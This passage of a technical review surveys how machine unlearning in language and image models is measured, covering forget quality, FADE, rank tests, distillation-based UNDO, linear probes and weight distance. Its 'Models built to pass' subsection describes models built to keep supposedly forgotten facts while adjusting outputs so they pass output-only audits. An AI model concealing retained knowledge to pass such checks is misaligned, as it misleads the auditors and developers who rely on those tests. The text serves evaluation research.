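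A retained-only model will sometimes guess right, so a low ratio on one question proves little. Forget quality compares the ratios for the whole forget set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test plots the share of questions with a ratio below each value, one curve per model, and finds the largest vertical gap $D$ between the curves. With $n$ questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give reduces to

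$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Forget quality is this p-value. A high value means the test detects no difference between the two models. For Llama 2 7B with 10% of the authors in the forget set, the original model scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against the retained-only model. Models that had all missed the same forget questions scored between 0.77 and 0.99 against each other.

The truth ratio is good at detecting whether a model has learned the forget data, but it is less reliable for judging unlearned models. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested twelve measures on 30 models that had learned the forget data and 30 that had not. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, scoring 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, many unlearned models that passed the truth ratio test regained the knowledge faster than a model trained only on the retained data when both were fine-tuned on the forget data.

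The p-value computed from the ratios also depends heavily on the number of questions. If the largest gap between the curves is 0.2, the p-value is 0.40 with the 40 questions of TOFU's smallest forget set, 0.0007 with 200 questions, and 0.0000002 with 400. The same gap passes easily on the smallest forget set and fails badly on the largest, so scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports forget quality only in an appendix because the score was so sensitive and often very low.

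The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio came from. Like SCRUB's rewinding, it can therefore accept a model that correctly answers different questions than a retained-only model would.

Maini and colleagues also point out that a model producing gibberish may give true and false answers equally tiny probabilities, which can make its truth ratios look like a retained-only model's. They argue that such a model would do badly on utility, a separate score for questions about retained authors, real authors and general knowledge. But utility does not cover forget questions, so a model that breaks down only on those could do well on both scores.

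### Changing the reference answers

Forget quality also depends on which wording of the true answer goes into the ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of TOFU. They report the logarithm of the p-value, so zero is a perfect score. With paraphrased answers in the ratio, unlearning raised the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited answers from the forget set word for word, such as that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. With the original answers in the ratio, the score fell to −31.05.

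Maini and colleagues avoided the original wording because training inflates its probability. Because the reference model never saw that wording, though, any inflation that remains in the unlearned model is a trace of the forget data, and the measure should count it.

The example is a little weaker than it looks, because a model scoring −5.03 already fails the test by a wide margin at the usual threshold of 0.05. The paraphrases had made the model look better without making it pass. Cho and colleagues describe the −31.05 as a base-10 logarithm, but with 40 questions per model the lowest possible value is about −22.7, so they may have used natural logarithms. With either base, the score fell sharply, and it also fell when they repeated the comparison with 10% of the authors forgotten.

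### FADE

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that uses no fixed answers at all. Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE, takes answers from each model and checks how likely the other model finds them. With $p_R$ for the retained-only model and $p_U$ for the unlearned one, the value for a prompt $c$ is

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_R(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\ln\frac{p_R(x\mid c)}{p_U(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_U(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\ln\frac{p_U(x\mid c)}{p_R(x\mid c)}\right]$$

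The first term is the forward KL divergence and the second is the reverse, so FADE is their sum. In the three-answer example from the first section, the original model has a FADE of 3.5 nats and the over-suppressed model has a FADE of 0.47 nats. For language models, Cho and colleagues estimate each term from 100 sampled answers per question. They also measure FADE between retained-only models trained with different random seeds, since no unlearning method can be expected to achieve a lower value.

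None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to this baseline. FADE rose during training with gradient ascent and with gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on retained data. It levelled off well above the baseline with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer refusals.

Their answers about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a civil engineer in the forget data, show what went wrong. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of some wrong answers to which the first retained-only model assigned high probability. A value of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 30%, and 14.4 to about one in two million.

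| Answer | Retained-only, seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Gradient ascent | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 1856 | 25.1 | 14.4 |
| Respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2112 | 29.9 | 20.6 |
| Dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 1736 | 25.9 | 16.1 |
| Accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 1608 | 25.2 | 13.8 |

Cho and colleagues overstate the agreement when they say that retained-only models consistently converge on similar answers, since "dietitian" is over a thousand times more likely with seed A than with seed C. But the unlearned models' answers differ much more from those of the retained-only models. Gradient ascent produced one word repeatedly, and NPO produced unrelated text. The DPO model's most likely answers included a refusal and the true answer, civil engineer.

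A fifth method, inverted hinge loss, had near-perfect forget quality and utility with 10% of the authors forgotten, but when asked about the father, the resulting model repeated the word "the". Maini and colleagues had hoped the utility score would catch this failure.

FADE does not distinguish between kinds of mismatch. It adds up differences over every token and has no upper limit, so a long stretch of gibberish can score far worse than a fluent answer that reveals the forgotten information. A rare leak hardly affects the score. Suppose an unlearned model gives someone's real phone number in 1% of its answers, while a model trained only on the retained data would do so once in a billion. The leak adds only about 0.16 nats to FADE, so developers concerned about leaks have to test for them separately.

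### The same measure on images

A similar problem appears in image generators. UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark of pictures in 50 artistic styles, on which Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benchmark's usual score is the share of pictures that a style classifier no longer assigns to the forgotten style. Image models don't give exact likelihoods, so FADE estimates them from how well each model removes noise from a picture. The values are therefore rougher than those for text, and the two are not comparable. For Van Gogh, the results were as follows:

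| Model | Not classified as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Second retained-only model | 99% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

The last four rows are unlearning methods, and all of them moved the model further from the retained-only model than it was at the start. The pattern was the same for Monet and Picasso. A retained-only model prompted for a Van Gogh hasn't learned his style, but its pictures still have a definite style of their own, which is much the same for every training seed. EDiff and ESD produce pictures with hardly any style. An observer who sees this only for Van Gogh prompts can guess that someone removed his style from the model.

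The table also shows why FADE can't replace a test for leaks. SalUn and ESD have nearly equal FADE values, but the classifier still labeled almost three quarters of SalUn's pictures as Van Gogh and none of ESD's. A developer worried about imitation would much prefer ESD. *TILDE* (2026), a later study of image models, avoids this problem by reporting accuracy scores alongside FADE.

### A test with invented facts

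FADE removes the dependence on fixed answers, but on TOFU it still uses the benchmark's own questions. An unlearned model could match a retained-only model on those questions but differ from it when they are reworded. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested this with small open models and made-up facts.

They continued training a base model on four facts to forget and four to retain, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. Each fact linked an invented subject to an invented object and appeared in three phrasings. This produced the original model, which they call the injected model. They then repeated the training without the forget facts to get the retained-only model. The retained facts keep the test from being trivial, because returning to the base model would remove them along with the forget facts.

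Yang and Yeung used nine models from five families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo 2), with five random seeds per model. They call each of the 45 combinations of model and seed a cell. In each cell they applied several unlearning methods at different strengths, producing 820 unlearned models in total. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and all the results come from one July 2026 preprint, so they may not carry over to large chat models or to facts about real people.

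The unlearning methods fall into two groups. Yang and Yeung call the first group restoration:

- KL reversion is the two-teacher training described earlier, with the base model as the teacher for forget prompts.
- Task-vector negation fine-tunes the base model on the forget facts alone, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.
- A mask switches off selected weights, using the same targets as KL reversion. It works only in the three families with a suitable architecture.

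The second group, suppression, consists of gradient ascent and NPO, each with extra training on retained facts.

Yang and Yeung first used the usual measure of closeness, the KL divergence from a model trained only on the retained data, computed on the phrasings used in training. KL reversion and task vectors ended about 2 to 4 nats away, while the suppression methods, gradient ascent and NPO, ended about 5 to 7 nats away, even after a search over 32 settings. The suppression methods made the forget facts much less likely than retraining does. Unlike retraining, they also left the model almost certain of the retained facts. On TOFU, with the small model Phi-1.5 and the benchmark's own retained-only model, KL reversion ended about 0.1 nats away and the suppression methods between 0.7 and 1.2.

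### Familiar and unfamiliar phrasings

This ranking depends on phrasings used in training or unlearning. Yang and Yeung also tested held-out paraphrases, which appear in no training or unlearning loss. They compared each unlearned model's negative log-likelihood for the forget facts with the level expected for facts it had never learned. A lower value means the model assigns the fact a higher probability.

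Models that looked adequate on the trained phrasings had an average loss on other phrasings 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). They therefore assigned the facts about 17 times the probability of an unknown fact. Training had suppressed the facts in the familiar wordings without removing them from the models.

The restoration methods failed in different ways. KL reversion came close to the retained-only model on the trained phrasings but mostly failed on new ones, as did gradient ascent and NPO. For these three methods, Yang and Yeung's held-out test rejected 77% to 87% of the unlearned models. Task vectors and masks carried the forgetting over to new phrasings better but damaged the retained facts. Restoration's advantage in the first comparison therefore holds only for the phrasings tested there.

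KL reversion is the method here most similar to those in earlier sections, since it trains on the outputs of a reference. Its loss can only correct the model's outputs on the prompts it includes. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found a similar weakness with real people from the RWKU benchmark, where unlearning one form of a fact left equivalent forms largely intact. A developer can add paraphrases to the training mixture, as Ji and colleagues did for ULD, but must then hold out other paraphrases for testing.

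### How much do retrained models differ?

A distance from the retained-only model is hard to interpret unless we know how far apart two retained-only models are. Yang and Yeung rebuilt their retained-only model three times in one cell for each model family and compared the scores of individual facts on held-out paraphrases. In the middle family, 90% of the differences were below 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. This 90th percentile ranged from 0.82 nats in the most stable family to 2.92 nats in Qwen2.5.

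In Qwen2.5, two models retrained without the forget data can differ on a single fact by as much as the average gap between the unlearned models and models that never saw that data. Retraining noise doesn't explain that gap, because noise should raise scores on individual facts as often as it lowers them, while the average gap is in one direction. But the noise does mean that a single tolerance won't work for every model family. Three retrained models are also very few for estimating a 90th percentile.

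The original model varies from one training run to the next as well. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each classifier. If $I$ is the number of trained models and $J$ the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

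$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances that come from training and from unlearning. Many papers train one model and repeat the unlearning several times, but that shrinks only the second term. For most methods in the main image experiment, the first term was the larger one. Lanyon and colleagues add that training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU takes about ten minutes, so small benchmarks have little excuse for using a single seed.

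### A rank test that needs no retrained model

Most developers have no retained-only model to compare with. Yang and Yeung designed a test that uses the base model and 16 extra invented facts that no model ever trained on. For each forget fact and each unseen fact, they calculate

$$\Delta=\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{base}}$$

on held-out paraphrases, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood. If the base model gives a forget fact 9 nats and the unlearned model gives it 6, Δ is −3. If an unseen fact goes from 8.5 to 8.9, Δ is +0.4. Unlearning that damages the model in general should raise both kinds of Δ, so the comparison doesn't mistake damage for forgetting. The test then ranks all 20 values and rejects the model if the forget facts lie too far toward the bottom.

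Yang and Yeung found that an earlier version with four unseen facts could never reject anything. With $m$ forget facts and $n$ unseen ones, the most extreme ranking puts all the forget facts at the bottom. By chance this happens once in $\binom{m+n}{m}$ times. When a researcher tests $K$ unlearned models at once with an overall error rate α, a rejection is possible only if

$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}$$

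For 20 models and α = 0.05, the right side is 400. With four forget facts and four unseen ones, the left side is only 70, so even a model that remembered everything would pass. With 16 unseen facts, the left side is 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 unlearned models. Adding unseen facts takes almost no extra work, because nobody has to train a model on them.

To check the test, Yang and Yeung ran it on models whose history they knew, using a set of phrasings they had held back until then. It rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the retained-only model in 44. They also mixed the two models' weights, and the test accepted more of the mixtures the closer they were to the retained-only model. These results are clean, but each cell has only four forget facts, and the original model is easy to reject.

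A model can pass the test and still differ from one that never learned the facts. The test checks only for remaining knowledge, so it cannot reject a model that has forgotten far too much. With so few facts, it may also miss a small amount of remaining knowledge. Among the 322 unlearned models that passed, the median gap between forget and unseen facts was 1.93 nats, about twice the 0.93 nats that Yang and Yeung treated as retraining noise. Within that 0.93-nat tolerance, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that never learned the facts.

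### The reference fails a certificate

Yang and Yeung had hoped to certify good unlearning with three checks. A model had to pass the rank test and keep its negative log-likelihood on retained facts at or below 0.5 nats. It also had to pass a round-trip test, in which they taught it the forget facts again and then measured its distance from the original model on other text. The limit for that distance was also 0.5 nats.

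Only three of the 820 unlearned models passed all three checks. To see whether the methods were at fault, Yang and Yeung ran the same checks on the retained-only model, which passed all three in only one of 45 cells. It usually passed the rank test, but it met the limit for retained facts in only 11 cells and the round-trip limit in seven.

Almost no model could have met the limits. The original model had trained on the retained facts, yet it met the limit for those facts in only four cells, with a median of 1.20 nats. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cells, because further training on facts it had already learned moved it away from where it started, generally by more as the number of training steps grew.

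They then set limits relative to what the original and retained-only models achieved, with a margin for retraining noise, and required the forget facts to be neither too likely nor too unlikely. Under these rules, 38 unlearned models passed, across 15 cells. Of the 38 models, 29 were Qwen2.5 models, whose retraining noise allowed the widest margin. When the narrowest margin was applied to every family, only four models passed. No model from KL reversion passed under the family-specific margins.

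The next table compares three ways of choosing the best unlearned model in those 15 cells. Distances are in nats from the retained-only model.

| How the model was chosen | Distance on held-out forget phrasings | KL divergence on trained phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on trained phrasings | 5.17 | 1.55 |
| Fixed limits | 3.30 | 2.10 |
| Limits relative to the reference | 0.80 | 3.56 |

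The two columns rank the choices in opposite orders. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that this is partly by construction, because the last method selects for a small distance in the first column. The first row does not have this problem. Choosing the best match on trained phrasings gave models that were far from the reference on phrasings that played no part in the selection.

### When the retained data give the answer away

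The rank test assumes that a properly unlearned model scores a forgotten fact like one it was never trained on. That holds for random invented facts but fails on TOFU. The retained-only Phi-1.5 model scores between about 0.5 and 2 nats on the forget answers, because it has learned the style of such answers from the other authors, while new questions score around 8 nats. Because of this gap, any model that behaves like the retained-only one appears to retain the forgotten facts, and the test rejected all 16 unlearned models with each of three seeds.

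Yang and Yeung prove a more general limit. Suppose two developers have the same scores for all their unlearned models and unseen facts, but only one developer's retained data imply the forgotten fact. The right amount of forgetting differs between them, but neither can tell from its measurements which case it is in. Under the paper's assumptions, a developer without a retained-only model can reliably choose the right amount only if the available scores determine how much that model would have forgotten.

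To spot the problem, they also suggest giving the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and checking how well it predicts the fact compared with the original model. If it does nearly as well, the retained data probably reveal the fact. In a controlled experiment, the gap measured this way had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the retained-only and original models, but differed from it by 1.7 nats on average. The method also requires someone to find the right evidence, which is much harder in a web-scale corpus.

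### Models built to pass

All of these tests assume that nobody has designed the model to pass them. Yang and Yeung also built models that still contained the facts they were supposed to forget and only adjusted their outputs to conceal this. In 12 of the 45 cells, such a model passed every check based on outputs alone, including the one for forgetting too much. The adjustment was the same in every cell, so one tailored to the test would probably succeed more often.

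Another experiment used a system that sent questions about forgotten subjects to the base model and everything else to the original model. The rank test detected this system in 35 of 45 cells, because the two models treated unfamiliar facts slightly differently.

An output test contains a finite number of questions. For any fixed list, there could be a model that gives suitable answers to every question on it but still reveals the forgotten facts when someone asks something else. The test could not distinguish this model from one that had really forgotten, because their results would be identical. Yang and Yeung use this argument to explain the limits of their certificate, but don't present it as a formal proof.

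Keeping the questions secret and drawing them at random makes cheating harder. If a model leaks on 1% of possible wordings, 300 random questions will miss every leak only about 5% of the time. But the questions must be drawn from a range that includes the leaking wordings, and a model that leaks a fact under very few wordings could still pass. Yang and Yeung limit their claim to tests that use only outputs and must cover every possible model. An auditor who knows how the developer trained the model, or who can inspect and retrain its weights, has more evidence than the outputs alone.

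## What a match in outputs leaves in the weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues ran relearning tests on models whose outputs almost exactly matched those of a reference model trained only on the retained data. One of these models regained the forgotten skill much faster than the reference model learned it.

### Two students of the same teacher

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment on two skills. For the first, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the forget set, so the retained-only model trained on the English alone. For the second, they trained a model with 300 million parameters on English text mixed with equations and short word problems covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The retained-only model got extra English text in place of the multiplication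 and division.

The retained-only model then served as the teacher for two students of the same size, one starting as a copy of the original model and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's probabilities on retain and forget text by minimizing the forward KL divergence, which fell close to zero. In the language experiment, this took a full pass through the original model's training mixture of English and Korean. By comparison, oracle matching took less than 5% of a training run in Georgiev and colleagues' image experiments, so too little fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the results that followed.

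The relearning test consisted of 500 training steps on forget data, or about 8 million tokens for Korean. Lee and colleagues repeated it at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and judged each model by the rate that recovered the most at each point.

| Model | Starting weights | What it learned from | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained-only teacher | random | the retained data | slow |
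| First student | the original model's | the teacher's outputs | fast |
| Second student | random | the teacher's outputs | about as slow as the teacher |

The first student relearned faster than the other two models at every learning rate, in both experiments.

The two students had the same teacher, training text and size, so the difference in how quickly they relearned must come from their starting weights. Copying the teacher's outputs and processing Korean text during distillation don't explain it, because the second student did both and was still slower. Its teacher couldn't predict Korean, so the student could learn little Korean from it. The first student relearned faster because matching the teacher's outputs left in place something the original model had learned.

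The divergence is an average over many tokens, so even with a value close to zero, the first student may have kept faint traces of Korean in its outputs. Traces that small would be very hard to find by asking the model questions, but the relearning test revealed the difference within a few hundred steps.

### How a skill can be present but unused

This can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose its output is $a \times b$, where $a$ is the strength of an internal feature and $b$ is the connection from that feature to the output, and the forgotten answer is 5. A model that learned the feature but had its output suppressed has $a = 5$ and $b = 0$, and a model that never learned it has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, so both output zero.

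We now train both models toward 5 by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.02. Each step changes $b$ by an amount proportional to $a$, so the model with the strong feature recovers almost at once.

| Training steps | Output, suppressed model | Output, model that never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 4.87 | 0.006 |

Output matching can't correct this difference. Once both models give the right output, the matching loss is zero and no longer changes $a$.

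Lee explains the real experiment in a similar way in a personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so the easiest path for later training is to reconnect the suppressed behaviour to structure that is still there. Lee says the unlearning literature consistently supports this account but admits having no formal argument that it must be true.

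### Unlearn first, then distil

The second student is useful only as a control, because making its teacher requires a full retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore used a model that had been through ordinary unlearning as the teacher and distilled it into a network with random weights, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

The experiments used three unlearning methods for the teacher: gradient difference; maximum-entropy training, which pushes the outputs on forget text toward an even spread over all tokens; and representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget text. With all three, the distilled student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the retained-only model.

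The student's resistance to relearning depended on how well its teacher had forgotten. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The maximum-entropy teacher scored 1.3% and 80%. The RMU student was less resistant to relearning. A teacher can presumably pass on a skill even when its answers are wrong, since the student learns from the probabilities of every token, and these may still slightly favour the right answer.

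None of these teachers matches the outputs of a model trained only on the retained data. Maximum-entropy training raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, close to the 12.45 nats from guessing uniformly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Gradient difference raised it to 35.1 nats, far worse than uniform guessing. A model trained only on English would probably do slightly better than uniform guessing, if only because Korean web pages contain numbers and punctuation. Distillation removes much of what was hidden in the weights, but the student still copies the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't match the reference either.

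### UNDO and the price of robustness

Training a student from random weights takes about as many steps as training the original model. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, tries to reduce this by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

1. Unlearn the forget set with an ordinary method to get a suppressed model with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$.
2. Shrink those weights and add random noise.
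3. Distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on retained data, or until it has gone through the training data once.

The second step uses the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights of the kind that normally starts a training run, α sets how much of the old model to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, the result is a new random network, which makes the method the same as Unlearn-and-Distill.

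In most of the experiments β was only 0.1, so the main effect was to shrink the weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the random draw for it is −0.20. With α = 0.6, the weight becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × (−0.20), or 0.188. Shrinkage accounts for 0.30 of the 0.312 drop and noise for 0.012. Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α and that shrinkage alone could work.

Robustness and training time both rose with α. In the language experiment, α = 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably, while the arithmetic experiment required at least 0.55 for this. At α = 0.6, the repair took around 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as the retained-only model and used 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining.

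That saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher on the same text. By the usual estimate, running a model forward takes about a third as much compute as a training step. With a teacher the same size as the student, 60–80% of the steps would therefore need about 80–107% of the compute.

The student also has a lower target. In the arithmetic experiment, unlearning reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%, and a student can stop at 95% of that, or about 75.5%.

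The larger saving is in labelling, because retraining without the forget data requires a developer to find all of it in the training corpus. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which was enough to suppress the skill in the teacher. The distillation then used the whole corpus without labels.

### UNDO on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B, an existing open model, using the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They used α = 0.25 with no noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. Gemma's original training used 2 trillion tokens, while the repair used 300 million, or 0.015% as many.

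UNDO made both maximum-entropy training and RMU more resistant to relearning in both subjects. Lee and colleagues tried several relearning datasets and formats, and reported whichever worked best against each method. But the repaired models also lost general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. With higher values of α, the model never recovered. The table shows its MMLU score after repair, compared with about 25% for guessing.

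| α | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.60 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models, Gemma did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair and expect a company with the original training data and more compute to do better. This is plausible, since repair at α = 0.6 used a fifth to a third of the training data in the small experiments, but nobody has shown it on a model of this size. The test also had no Gemma trained only on the retained data, so it shows that UNDO slowed relearning but not how close the result came to such a model.

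### Hidden layers behind the right outputs

Relearning tests show that information about the forget data survived unlearning, but not where in the weights it is. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) built a model in which that location is known. They froze every layer except the last in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained the last layer to reproduce the original model's outputs with one class's logit set to minus infinity, which closely resemble the outputs of a model retrained without that class.

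This method took 6.2 seconds. Of the six methods compared, it came closest to retraining on a membership attack and second closest on a direct comparison of outputs. But it left every layer before the last unchanged, so those layers still processed photographs of the forgotten class as before.

Jeon and colleagues replaced the last layer of several unlearned models with a new one and trained only that layer, using 2% of the original data. The model trained only on the retained data reached at most 41% accuracy on the forgotten class. Models from some unlearning methods, including Chundawat and colleagues' two-teacher scheme, exceeded 82%.

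To turn this into a score, Jeon and colleagues estimate how much each layer's activations $Z_\ell$ reveal about $Y$, a yes-or-no label for whether a photograph belongs to the forgotten class. The quantity is mutual information, written $I(Z_\ell;Y)$, which is zero when the activations reveal nothing. Their information difference index, or IDI, adds up the differences over all the layers:

$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{unlearned}};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{\text{retained-only}};Y)\big]}{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{\text{retained-only}};Y)\big]}$$

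A score of 1 means the unlearned model holds as much information about the forget data as the original model, and 0 means it holds only as much as the retained-only model. A negative score means unlearning went too far. The two-teacher scheme scored 1.01 on CIFAR-10 and 1.15 when the task was to forget five classes of ImageNet, so by this measure it removed no information from the hidden layers. SCRUB scored −0.06 on CIFAR-10, which is close to ideal, but 0.52 on ImageNet.

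Because the index is a sum, errors in different layers can cancel. Suppose the information in three layers is 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 in the original model and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in the retained-only one. An unlearned model with 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02 gets a perfect score of zero, even though its second layer has lost no information and its third has lost too much.

### A retained-only model has useful features too

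Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, describe how classifiers hide a class in this way. The last layer has a set of weights for each class, and it gives a photograph a high score for a class when the photograph's features line up with that class's weights. In a fully trained network, each class's weights point toward the average features of its photographs. After unlearning, the weights for the retained classes still did, but those for the forgotten class had turned away from its photographs' features, which still formed a recognisable group.

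Changing only the last layer was often enough to pass the usual tests. When Gao and colleagues limited SCRUB to that layer on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class was still zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.1%, compared with 91.4% when they applied SCRUB to the whole network.

The table shows the accuracy on the forgotten classes of a linear probe trained on each model. A linear probe is a new last layer on top of frozen features. The SalUn method trains on random labels but changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

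| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retained-only | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |

The retained-only row is the baseline for the others, because a network that has never seen a class still learns edges, textures and shapes from the other classes, and a probe can use them to recognise the missing one. On CIFAR-100, both unlearned models scored below the retained-only model, so their high scores are no evidence that they kept anything from the forget set. On Tiny-ImageNet, they scored about 26 points above it, which suggests that they kept something. SCRUB was close to retraining on CIFAR-10 and far from it on the harder dataset, the same pattern that Jeon and colleagues found.

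The result also depends on how much data the probe trains on. On CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, the retained-only model reached 77% when Gao and colleagues trained the probe on the full dataset, including the forgotten class, but no more than 41% when Jeon and colleagues used 2% of the dataset. With enough examples, a probe partly measures how well the new layer can learn the class from scratch.

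Gao and colleagues propose tying each class's weights to its average features, so that training can't hide a class by turning its weights away from those features. With one unlearning method, this reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31%. They consider scoring below the retained-only model an advantage, which may suit capability removal but does not match retraining.

### Distance from the original weights

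A developer can measure how far the weights have moved without running a probe or a relearning test. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that this distance predicts how well an image classifier resists relearning. Their main forget set was 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They chose unusual ones because a model trained only on the retained data already recognises typical aeroplanes, which leaves almost nothing to relearn.

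The model trained only on the retain set classified fewer than half of the unusual forget photographs correctly. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB, reduced the original model's accuracy to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the retain set alone. The retained-only model's accuracy on the forget photographs hardly changed, but accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for models unlearned with SCRUB and some other methods. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, so they must have come from the models' own weights.

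The methods that failed this test had moved the weights only a short distance from the original model, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. Methods that moved them further resisted relearning better. A second measure was accuracy along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retained-only model, but not between the original and SCRUB. One method produced a large collapse without moving the weights very far, and it resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved them furthest. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably.

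They then designed methods to increase the distance. The simplest adds random noise to every weight and fine-tunes on the retain set, which is close to UNDO without the teacher. Another uses a training objective that directly rewards distance from the old weights. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy.

The link between distance and resistance to relearning depends on how the weights moved. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes many weights, but the network still computes exactly the same outputs and relearns at the same speed. Someone could make the distance large this way without removing anything. Distance is therefore useful for comparing methods whose developers had no incentive to inflate it, but it can't prove that a particular model has forgotten the data.

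The student's distance from the original model helps explain Lee and colleagues' results. A student that starts from the original model can match a reference without moving far, as Georgiev and colleagues found with oracle matching. Starting from random weights makes that impossible, and UNDO's α sets how far the student has to be from the original before the repair begins.

### From small models to large ones

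A single counterexample, even in a model with 100 million parameters, refutes the claim that matching the outputs of a model trained only on the retained data guarantees removal. Small experiments are weaker evidence of how often matching fails or how much compute a remedy would need for a large model. Korean also made up half of the language model's training data, while most deletion requests concern a tiny part of a model's data. A whole language may leave much more reusable structure in the weights than one person's address does.

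Some evidence comes from larger models, though not with oracle matching. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied six standard unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model. After 100 successive deletion requests handled by gradient ascent, the model's next-token accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 9.1% on forget text and from 65.5% to 6.2% on retained text. Brief fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 80.0% on forget text and 65.0% on retained text.

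At six times the learning rate, the same method reduced both figures to zero, and fine-tuning restored them to only about 2%, but the model had also lost everything else. Xu and colleagues found that the hidden layers had changed little in the models that recovered and a great deal in those that did not.

The experiment had no retained-only model for comparison, so some of the recovery on forget text may be new learning. The recovery on retained text is harder to explain as new learning, because brief fine-tuning could hardly have rebuilt a language model from scratch.

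### Can robust removal be cheap?

Lee suspects that no method will remove a learned capability both robustly and with little compute. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that training compresses everything into weights that are useful for prediction, with the same weights supporting many behaviours. Removing one capability therefore means rebuilding the structure it shares with the others, and the compute required depends on how much has to change. Lee writes that the goal "itself may be incoherent" for networks of this kind.

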